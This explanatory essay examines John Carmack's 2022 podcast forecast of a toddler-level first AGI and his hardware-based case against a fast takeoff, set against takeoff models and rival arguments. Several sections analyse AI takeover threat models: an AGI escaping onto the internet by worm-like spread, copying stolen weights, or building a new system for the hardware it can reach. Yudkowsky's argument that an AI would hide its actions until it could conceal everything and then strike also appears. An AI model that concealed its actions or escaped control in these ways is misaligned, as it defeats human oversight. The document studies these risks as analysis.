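# John Carmack's "learning disabled toddler" AGI and his case against a fast takeoff

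## What did John Carmack say about a toddler and a fast takeoff?

John Carmack is an American programmer who co-founded the game studio id Software and led the programming of *Wolfenstein 3D*, *Doom* and *Quake*. He later built suborbital rockets at Armadillo Aerospace and was chief technology officer of the virtual reality company Oculus. In November 2019 he announced that he would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2019) reposted, he appealed to "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic", arguing that even a modest chance of making a difference to something so valuable was reason enough to try. In August 2022 he raised $20 million for his AGI startup, Keen Technologies. That month, in a five-hour interview on episode 309 of the Lex Fridman Podcast,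 *John Carmack*, he said that the first recognisable AGI would be something like a very limited small child. He also said that he did not believe in a "fast takeoff", in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it almost at once.

Carmack acknowledged that he was new to AI research. He told Fridman he had learned the field from a binder of papers that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had picked out for him. But he had spent decades making programs run fast, and he based his argument on chips, cables and construction schedules. The takeoff debate had largely relied on other kinds of evidence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of one of its best-known exchanges, is mostly about growth curves, chimpanzees, the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb. Carmack doubted a fast takeoff even though he was optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive.

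### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and people who argue about its speed often mean different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the older scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On that scale a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the simple model that goes with it:

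rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the AI itself supplies most of the effort. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the optimization power, which brings the next gain sooner. People call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

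In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging the speed of a takeoff by the economy instead of the machine. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives his definition: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be a drastic break with ordinary life. It counts as slow because it would give warning, with the world going through a strange phase before a far stranger one. AI Impacts searched estimates of past output for periods in which the economy doubled without having earlier doubled over a span four times as long, and found none later than 3000 BC.

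The two scales can classify the same future differently. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in eight months, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate. Christiano would call it slow if the economy had already doubled over a four-year period, and fast if growth had jumped straight from today's pace to a one-year doubling.

Even a "slow" takeoff could be uncomfortably fast. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson thinks "slow" is a misnomer for the kind of takeoff he models. He expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Christiano's outlook in late 2026 is more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AIs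 within six to twelve months.

Carmack didn't define a fast takeoff, but on the podcast he dismissed the idea of an AI that goes "boom" and takes over the world "in an instant", which is the minutes-to-days end of Bostrom's scale. He offered much less argument against a takeoff that lasts a year or two. He expected people to have time to debate safety once the first signs of AGI appeared, which suggests he was thinking in years, though he never gave a figure.

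### The podcast passage

Two machine-made transcripts of the episode circulate. In the one with timestamps, Carmack speaks of a child who can be "trained and learned". The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript without timestamps has the more grammatical "trained and learn", but it omits some short phrases, including "of AGI in 2030" just after "signs of life". The two transcripts agree on the sentences about the toddler and the fast takeoff, except for small words.

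Carmack had already touched on the subject while talking about self-driving cars. He gave a 50% chance that within eight years there would be "signs of life of AGI", which people could then put through driver's ed if they needed to. He was half joking, but he kept to the same order of events for the rest of the interview: researchers first get something that can learn, then teach it.

The main passage begins just after four hours, at 4:04, where Carmack said that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions, so one person could conceivably write it. At 4:05 he bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He said that combining those insights with the available data and large numbers of GPUs, the chips on which most large AI systems train and run, would produce something that behaved "like a human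 being or like a living creature". People could then educate it until it became a "universal remote worker", able to do anything a person does through a computer.

Carmack explained the short-code claim more fully in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview in that outlet's 2023 magazine. He said a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte, of which perhaps 40 megabytes specify the brain. The Chrome browser, by comparison, has 20 or 30 million lines of code. So the genetic instructions for a general intelligence are small, even though the brain that grows from them is enormously complex. This is a decent argument about the size of the program, but it has little bearing on how hard the program is to find, since evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find one. Carmack conceded as much in the same interview, calling the ground between the present and AGI "murky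 and cloudy".

These premises are in slight tension with his rejection of a fast takeoff. If only a few insights are missing, and the hardware and data are already in place, the last insight might produce a sudden jump. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance for AI algorithms could be very low in this way, if one final key insight arrives when much else is ready. Carmack accepted most of these conditions but denied that a sudden jump would follow.

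At 4:06, Carmack said that a couple of years earlier he had put the chance of signs of life "somewhere" in 2030 at 50%, and that he now put it at 55 or 60% because he sensed some acceleration. By "somewhere" he meant the whole field, not his own company. He added at 4:08 that eight years put him on the optimistic side but not on the fringe. As he recalled, a group of experts ten years before would have given a median of 50 to 70 years, and the estimates had been falling since.

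At 4:09, he said, "I do not believe in fast takeoffs." He said it wasn't credible that AI would suddenly take over the world and mentioned "a lot of reasons", but explained only one here. He expected to see systems that behaved like animals first, and then animal-like systems with a human voice. He said he had urged Elon Musk to give a voice box to the pig at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and let it start learning words. He thought animal intelligence was closer to human intelligence than most people like to think, along a "smooth spectrum", and that culture and the means of communication made the gap look wider than it is.

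A smooth spectrum from animal to human intelligence makes it more likely that people will see AGI coming, but it is weaker evidence that progress will be slow. Progress can be both smooth and fast, and if the distance from animal to human is short, a system that has reached animal level has little left to cover. Carmack gave another reason to expect a slower pace only when Fridman pressed him half an hour later. He said the first AGI would need thousands of GPUs in a data center, and data centers take years to build.

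### What the toddler stands for

Fridman then asked whether "signs of life" meant signs that a human could interpret. Carmack answered at 4:10 with the example of "a learning disabled toddler, some kind of real special needs child" who can "still interact with their favorite TV show and video game" and whom people can train in a way that looks appreciably human. The comparison with disabled children is Carmack's own and is jarring. "Toddler-level learner" conveys the same technical point, that the system knows and can do very little but learns from experience roughly as a child does.

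Carmack used the example to mark the point at which AGI would be recognizable. Once a toddler-level learner exists, he said, its makers can put "an army" of engineers, cognitive scientists and child development specialists to work on it. Unlike schoolteachers, they can roll the system back to a saved copy if a month of lessons leaves it worse off. They can also run A/B tests, giving different lessons to identical copies and keeping whatever works better. By repeating this, they would find what he called a "golden path" through the curriculum. From that point on, he thought, AGI was "a done deal".

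Carmack's toddler prediction is about the order of events and what people will be able to notice. He did not say that AGI would stay at the level of a small child or develop at a child's pace, and rollbacks and parallel copies are reasons to expect it to do neither. He also did not say how long the army would need, so the prediction is consistent with a schooling of ten months or ten years. He thought work on safety should start at the toddler stage and would be premature before then.

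Fridman raised the possibility that people could miss the moment. Carmack replied that some would never believe it and that he did not care, since the argument would end when the systems started doing people's jobs. That reply weakens the toddler as a public warning, because a machine that does paid work is much more advanced than one that enjoys a television program. If doubters hold out until machines do paid work, they will not heed the warning that the toddler was supposed to provide.

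He was clearer that the best systems of 2022 did not qualify. At 4:13 he said of them that "you push something in, something comes out on the end". Such a system was "not a being", however impressive its output, because it was not going through a lifelong process of learning. A clumsy system that kept learning might therefore have met his standard, while a high score on a difficult exam would not have been enough.

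### The forecast after the podcast

In an interview with Dallas Innovates, Carmack described the toddler again, this time without mentioning disability. He said it would be conscious and "a being" that people could interact with and teach, but "it's not Einstein, it can't even do multiplication". He again gave a 60% chance of clear signs of life by 2030, added a 95% chance by 2050, and thought it "very likely" that AGI would come in the 2030s. He said signs of life need not mean any large economic effect.

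Carmack's new description differed in two ways. It required consciousness, which he had dismissed on the podcast as unimportant to intelligence. He also now described signs of life as a being that most people would recognize as intelligent and "sort of on the same level" as humans, which is well beyond a toddler who cannot multiply. The toddler is the better standard for scoring the forecast, because Carmack used it on both occasions and tied it to things an observer could check.

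Carmack made the third statement on September 25, 2023, when he announced a partnership with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward). Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) gives their aim as "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including "AGI signs of life". At the event, hosted by Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute), Carmack said that something "really big and important" was six, seven or eight years from being publicly visible, or 2029 to 2031. Both the aim and the timeline match what he had told Fridman.

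Headlines changed Carmack's prediction of a prototype by 2030. *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*, from the local news site Taproot Edmonton, leaves "prototype" out of its title but includes it in the second sentence. TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized in 2030* had the boldest headline, though the article correctly mentions a prototype that "shows signs of life". It also sets Carmack's date beside a think tank's warning that AI might be beyond human control by 2030, a fear he had spent part of the podcast dismissing. Thubron's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* was milder, and "breakthrough" is a fair word for a first toddler-level learner.

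The two technology sites contradict each other about Sutton. TweakTown reports that he called AGI feasible with current technology, while Thubron reports that he called it infeasible with current techniques. Thubron's version fits Sutton's later views far better. When Sutton left Keen in July 2026 to found the company Oak Lab, he described current deep-learning methods as "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

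Some outlets got the date right. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* kept "signs of life" in a subheading, and Futurism had earlier reprinted the line about multiplication in full. But a profile that accompanied the 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, introduced a less obvious error. It gives "the effort" a 60% chance of initial success by 2030 in a passage about Carmack working on his own in Dallas, so a reader could easily take that as the odds for Keen. Carmack's 60% was the chance that anyone, anywhere, would succeed, and he spoke of "a couple percent" when asked about himself.

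## Why did he think hardware limits rule out an overnight takeoff?

When Fridman asked at 4:35 why there would be no fast takeoff, Carmack answered with hardware. About ten minutes earlier he had estimated what an AGI would cost to run. Taken together, his remarks on the Lex Fridman Podcast make an argument in six steps:

1. The first human-level AGI will need thousands of GPUs.
2. Nobody can rent that many at short notice.
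3. Data centers take years to build.
4. An AGI that tried to take over other computers could open network connections only so fast.
5. Its software will suit one particular set of chips and interconnect (the links that carry data between chips), so it won't run just anywhere.
6. A million phones might run it, but at about a thousandth of the speed.

The later steps depend on the first, because an AGI that fit on one ordinary server could get around them. None of the steps applies to an AGI that gets smarter through better algorithms on the machine it already has.

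### One machine, 128 copies

Carmack said everyone was still guessing how much compute an AGI would need. His own guess started from the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. He doubted that a model needs a weight (an adjustable number in a neural network) for every synapse. In the Dallas Innovates interview, he put the gap between GPT-3 and the brain at a factor of about 500 and called that estimate "extremely pessimistic".

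A figure of thousands of GPUs could come from assuming a model with 100 trillion weights, about one for each synapse in the brain. At two bytes each, the weights would fill 200 terabytes. A top GPU of 2022 held 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 2,500 GPUs. Carmack also wanted the system to run in real time, at about 30 frames a second, so that people could talk to it over Zoom. A GPU of that generation read roughly 2 terabytes a second from its memory, so a model that used every weight in every frame would need about 3,000 GPUs. A model a tenth of that size would need about 300. Carmack expected to need fewer weights than the brain has synapses, so "thousands" is a generous estimate.

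Fetching a weight from memory takes longer than doing arithmetic with it. Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for many copies of the AGI in little extra time, so Carmack expected the first machine to run a "clan" of 128 copies at once.

If the machine had 4,000 GPUs, a number chosen only for illustration, each copy would take about 31 GPUs on average. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would run 3,200 copies and a million would run 32,000. But 31 GPUs alone couldn't run one copy, because the smallest working unit is the whole 4,000-GPU machine.

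Carmack thought an AGI's time might cost $1,000 an hour at first, then fall to $1 over a couple of decades as hardware became more cost-effective. Running an AGI around the clock would cost $8.8 million a year at the first price and $8,760 at the second. The price would halve about every two years. A takeoff driven only by cheaper hardware would be slow even on Bostrom's scale.

The first step rules out an AGI emerging on a hobbyist's computer and hiding there. It doesn't establish how long an AGI would continue to need more hardware than that.

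### Renting and building

Thousands of rented GPUs have to be in one place, on one fast network, so an AGI couldn't double its hardware in an afternoon with a stolen credit card. This requirement slows a company much less, because a lab can now get far more than 4,000 GPUs by signing a contract. SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents (one equals the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU).

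Carmack's claim that data centers take years to build has held up less well. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it was told Colossus 1 would take 24 months, but built it in 122 days in 2024. It then doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Its own timeline runs to 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, so those two figures leave out about two months. They also exclude constructing the building, because xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, as gentic.news notes. The site ran partly on gas turbines, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs at the peak. Even allowing for these shortcuts, xAI took four months to install 25 times the hardware of the illustrative first AGI.

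Its successor took longer to build but is far bigger. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began beside an existing building in February 2025. The first roughly 110,000 processors were running by October, under eight months later. By June 2026, under sixteen months after clearing began, the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. By late November it had grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, and it leads Epoch AI's list of 99 sites.

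Other projects have been slower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, but the site took a few months longer. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had its first buildings running within 12 months, but it went offline for days at a time in its first winter, and later buildings fell behind schedule, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Carmack had told Fridman about a similar setback at a data center whose builders wired the network wrong and spent a month redoing it. Abilene still reached about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts on November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

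Ordinary data center developers still face the delays Carmack described. According to Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, the building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, and the average wait for power is four years. The richest AI companies avoid part of that wait by generating their own electricity.

"Years" is about right for building a new gigawatt site but too long for a cluster of even a hundred thousand GPUs. Still, four months is much longer than a takeoff that is supposed to last days. If an AGI needs much more hardware to go from human level to far beyond it, these construction times rule out an overnight takeoff. A takeoff over a year or two remains possible, especially since the most compute at any single site has doubled every seven months since 2024.

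Growth on that scale would also be hard to keep secret. Epoch AI estimates the size of a site from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, which is too big to hide. But the first AGI could easily escape notice, because 4,000 H100-equivalents need only 3 to 4 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute, and Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

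### Escape onto the internet

Carmack called the idea of an AGI that escapes onto the internet and instantly takes over other systems "clearly nonsense", because "you just can't open TCP connections above a certain rate". Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol that requires two computers to exchange several messages before any data flows. Even a very clever attacker has to wait for those replies, and each connection also uses memory and processing time at both ends.

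This is the weakest step, because captured machines can help capture others. If each one took over one more per minute, the attacker would have a million in 20 minutes. An attacker can also avoid TCP. In 2003 the Slammer worm used a protocol that skips the opening exchange, and it reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. The limit on connections rules out an instantaneous takeover but still allows one that takes an afternoon.

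Carmack's better point is that an AGI might not be able to run on other machines even if it gained control of them. Engineers divide a large model among chips according to how much memory each chip has and how fast the links between them are. A system designed for one arrangement may run badly or not at all on another, so a program built for thousands of linked GPUs can't simply copy itself onto a bank's servers. People can adapt such a program to different hardware, though. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, Google's at Lake Mariner and Nvidia's at Colossus 2. The fifth step therefore rules out instant copying to arbitrary computers, but not a move to another large AI data center after some engineering work.

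Carmack said the code for an AGI would fit on a thumb drive, but anyone who stole it would still have to build the right data center and give the system the right "life experience curriculum". But a thief who also copied the trained weights could skip the curriculum and would need only the data center.

Fridman suggested that an AGI might spread over billions of smartphones instead. Carmack replied that adding up processing power is usually the easy part. A computer also needs memory to hold the data and bandwidth to move it, and the balance among the three has been "remarkably constant" since the first supercomputers. A shortage of any one leaves the others idle. According to xAI, each server in Colossus 1 has 2.8 terabits a second of network bandwidth, 28,000 times as much as a phone with a 100-megabit connection.

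Carmack guessed that a million phones would run an AGI at a thousandth of the speed of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse. At that rate, the phones would need about six weeks to do an hour of the warehouse system's thinking. That would rule out a single large mind spread across the world's phones and acting faster than people can respond. The argument doesn't apply to a model small enough for each phone to run a complete copy, since the copies would hardly need to communicate.

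### Training over slow links

Since 2022, researchers have made slow connections much less of an obstacle to training. In standard training, all the chips exchange corrections after every step, so one slow link or broken chip can delay the rest. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, gives each group of chips its own copy of the model. The groups train separately for a set number of steps, then send only the net change in their weights, which a second optimizer merges into a shared version. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100.

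A Google team removed the lockstep altogether in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program merges updates from the groups that have sent them, without waiting for the rest. The team simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Standard training did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could drop failed sections and continue. With sixteen decoupled groups, the figure was 86%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in one data center.

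Volunteers have also trained models over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model whose contributors could join and leave freely and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. *Agora* (2026) is the closest case to Carmack's phones. Its 330 contributors, most of them using consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model in 40 days. They split the model across machines and used a technique that cuts the traffic between its parts about a hundredfold.

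Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports Epoch AI's finding that decentralized runs still use only about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute is growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five years, but such rates seldom hold for that long. The economist Ege Erdil argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training, but that several small data centers might manage it together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that large companies had already trained several frontier models across more than one data center.

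All this weakens Carmack's picture of one purpose-built data center more than his argument about phones. Groups of chips can train separately for a while and combine their results later. A single mind that has to answer in real time can't postpone its internal communication, because each stage of the model depends on the output of the one before. Compression reduces the bandwidth needed but doesn't remove the delay on each link. A company could still save time by pooling its existing sites instead of building a new one.

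### Hardware that is already there

The construction argument assumes that the first AGI will have to wait for hardware, but the hardware may already be running other AI systems when the AGI arrives. The table applies the illustrative figure of 31 GPUs per copy to existing hardware, using Epoch AI's estimates, including the world total from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Human-level copies |
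|---|---|---|
| Illustrative first machine | 4,000 | 128 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 3,200 |
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | about 47,000 |
| All compute OpenAI used, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | about 56,000 |
| All AI compute in operation worldwide, end of 2025 | 16,000,000 | about 510,000 |

These headcounts are very rough. An H100 is faster than the GPUs Carmack could rent in August 2022, so the numbers could be higher. But H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, and the numbers could be lower if the copies run short of memory or bandwidth first. If the first machine took 10,000 GPUs instead of 4,000, every headcount after the first would fall by 60% but still be enormous.

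Carmack's plan strengthens the objection. He told Dallas Innovates that he was putting off large-scale computing until he had found the six missing insights, and that sufficient hardware would be "reasonably commonly available" within a decade. In a fireside chat about his startup, he reportedly said the compute was probably "not that large in the larger scheme of things". If the hardware is already common when someone finds the last insight, nobody has to build a data center to run the resulting AGI.

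His best reply would be that the first AGI would be like a toddler, and 56,000 systems at that level couldn't take over anything. They would need schooling first, some of it with people in real time. But spare hardware would shorten the schooling by letting the developers test many lessons in parallel, and Carmack said that running the system faster than real time would be "a great thing" if there was power to spare.

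He could also point out that the chips are already in use. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products, so its managers would have to stop other work to run copies of an AGI. People would therefore control the pace for a while, but a company that had just built the first AGI would probably free its research chips within days. The research half of OpenAI's compute alone would run about 28,000 copies.

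Another possible reply is that more copies don't make a smarter AI. Tens of thousands of human-level workers amount to a very large company, and going far beyond human level might take a bigger model and a bigger machine. The more those workers could achieve on the hardware they had, the weaker this reply is. The hardware already installed means that copying the first AGI on a large scale needn't take years, but it doesn't show that the first AGI would become superhuman overnight.

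### Data and power

Some retellings give Carmack reasons he didn't offer in this exchange. Silverton Consulting's *FAST(HARD) or Slow(soft)AGI takeoff*, a blog post about the episode, says his main reason was that large models need special hardware and "gobs and gobs of data", and that acquiring more hardware in secret would be slow. Carmack did talk about hardware in his answer to Fridman, but he didn't mention a shortage of data or the difficulty of secrecy.

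He seems to have thought data was plentiful. Half an hour earlier he had listed "the data that we all have access to" among the ingredients already in place. In the fireside chat he reportedly said the data was "not that large", because a year of life at 30 frames a second is about a billion video frames. In his view, a one-year-old has clearly become intelligent on roughly that much experience, so an AGI with the right algorithm shouldn't need the whole internet.

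He didn't mention electricity as a limit on AGI in the exchange either, although just before the AGI discussion he told Fridman that he had considered working on nuclear fission instead. Power would have been a good argument for him, and it has become a better one since. In 2022 he was picturing thousands of GPUs, which need a few megawatts. The largest sites of 2026 need more than a thousand megawatts, and many developers now wait longer for power than they take to put up the building.

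## How do proponents of a fast takeoff answer him?

People worried about AI risk discussed the podcast online, and two of their objections respond to Carmack by name. One is that an AGI tied to a particular machine could write or train a different system for whatever hardware it can reach, instead of copying itself. It would then not matter that, as Carmack says, software built for one arrangement of chips won't run on another. The commenter who raised this conceded that, if progress is smooth, the first AGI wouldn't be able to do it, though it might wait until it could. Designing a compact AI for unfamiliar hardware takes an expert, not a toddler-level learner, so the objection applies only once the schooling Carmack proposes has succeeded.

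The other objection is that if only a handful of insights are missing, progress is unlikely to be smooth. Carmack could reply that six insights spread over ten years would produce six moderate steps. But that assumes the last insight would contribute about as much as the others, and he gave no reason to think so.

The proponents who have argued most fully for a fast takeoff respond to arguments like Carmack's without mentioning him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, set out his case a year before the podcast. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, starts from nearly the same premises as Carmack but expects a fast takeoff.

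### A brain in a box

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become AGI. He thinks a fairly simple learning algorithm underlies human intelligence and that someone will eventually find it. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of roughly 100 million similar units and grows from a small genome. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Carmack drew a similar lesson from the size of the genome.

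The two men differ most over hardware. Carmack guessed that the first AGI would need thousands of GPUs. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI and run it at human speed. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute used for the LLMs of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s working near their peak would perform that many in about three weeks, which is close to the "couple weeks" Byrnes expects training to take on modest hardware.

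If Byrnes is right, the first step of Carmack's hardware argument fails, and so do the rest. Nobody would need to build a data center, because the chips already in use could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. But Byrnes's figure depends on his opinions about which of the brain's computations matter, and he doesn't defend it in the post. Carmack's figure is also a guess based on the brain, so neither is a firm basis for a forecast.

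Byrnes also gives a reason why a weak learner might quickly become a strong one. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which helps them advance quickly but makes it hard to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks a system able to reach human understanding this way could go past it with more training and a little extra engineering. Its developers could then enlarge it, speed it up and let its copies pool what they had learned.

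He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly everything) would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. Fifteen engineers could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the whole takeoff. At the lower limit, a single training run would pass both points within about a week. The AI wouldn't need to improve itself, because recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms, would be so low that ordinary human effort would be enough. Carmack's "army" of engineers and child development specialists would be far larger than the job required.

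In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a crude, inefficient version of the algorithm would come first. Running on a very large cluster, it would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Progress would then depend on how long it took to reduce the algorithm's compute needs from a thousand times those of a human brain to about the same amount.

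Greenblatt also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, partly because earlier ones did fairly well with human heuristics and imitation. He estimated that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes replied that today's LLMs correspond to the earlier Go programs, and the brain-like AI he expects corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this would be very different from the "brain in a basement" scenario, because LLMs would automate a lot of human work before the new approach overtook them using vast computing resources.

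Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm should be partly useful before it is complete. Someone answered that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until they fit the last piece. This is a good reply because researchers won't necessarily find the pieces in the order evolution did. If it is right, it also weakens Carmack's case, which relies on a long period in which the machine works, but not very well.

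Greenblatt has the stronger argument about hardware. Developers with a large cluster have good reason to try a promising algorithm on it before they know how to make the algorithm efficient. But this only partly supports Carmack, because the cluster would still be available when the algorithm improved.

### Small changes with large effects

Carmack also expected to see AGI coming because animal and human intelligence lie on a smooth spectrum. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had already debated that inference. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker system usually comes before a very powerful one, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect on the world. He noted that an almost critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one, but only by an hour. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of their impact.

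An AI's incentives could also change abruptly. According to Yudkowsky, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still hold back to avoid getting caught, and would act only once it could hide everything. A small gain in ability would completely change its behavior. He expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of very rapid growth in between.

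Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason to distrust the comparison with chimpanzees but not an independent reason to expect smooth progress. In his view, human evolution still shows that a small design change can produce a wide range of abilities.

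Christiano's point is strongest for companies that sell one model after another, since customers notice each improvement and pay for more. It is weaker for Carmack's plan, in which a small lab looks for a few missing ideas and has little to sell until it finds them. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to develop with similarly little notice and to become superintelligent before its makers have finished testing it.

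### Better software on the same chips

Even if Carmack and Greenblatt are right that the first AGI needs a large machine, researchers could then make its software more efficient. A thousandfold gain would let the illustrative 4,000-GPU machine run 128,000 copies instead of 128. If the copies do the research themselves, each improvement lets more of them work on the next. A software intelligence explosion is this loop speeding up on fixed hardware.

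The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't certain, because even a fully automated laboratory can slow down as ideas get harder to find.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in work for the research organization Forethought, stated that an explosion needs a "return" to software research above one. The return is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. When it is above one, the extra AI researchers more than make up for the harder problems and progress accelerates, but when it is below one, progress slows.

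How far the return is above or below 1 also matters. In the simplest case, where AIs do all the research and never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before if the return is 2, and twice as long if it is 0.5.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. Davidson and Eth's range is 1 to 4. Other researchers have found central values of 1.89 for language models, between 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 0.83 for computer chess. Most of these favor an explosion. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above one, while the ranges for computer vision and chess include values above and below one. All the estimates come from periods when people did the research and compute was growing, so they may not apply to AIs working on a fixed number of chips.

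### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments take compute. A million brilliant researchers sharing one cluster would spend much of their time waiting for it. This is the best argument that hardware would limit a takeoff, but Carmack talked about the machine an AGI would run on, not the experiments needed to improve it.

Economists describe the problem with a production function:

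Y = [aLʳ + (1 − a)Kʳ]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labor, K is compute, and a sets the relative weight of the two inputs. r measures how well one input can replace the other. When r is below zero, both inputs are essential, and adding labor alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. With a = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, Lʳ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so the ceiling is 0.5^(1/r). The table gives the pace as a multiple of its starting value, where L and K are both 1.

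| r | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no ceiling |

If the bottleneck is severe (r = −1), even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would need six months to make a year's worth of progress. If it is mild (r = −0.2), a thousandfold increase in labor would make the same progress in about five weeks, and an unlimited supply would make it in 11 days. A severe bottleneck therefore rules out a fast takeoff driven by software, but a takeoff over months is still possible with a mild one.

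In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that economists' estimates of r for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had argued from a study of American manufacturing, where r is about −0.4, that any software explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson doubts that such figures apply, because they come from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments.

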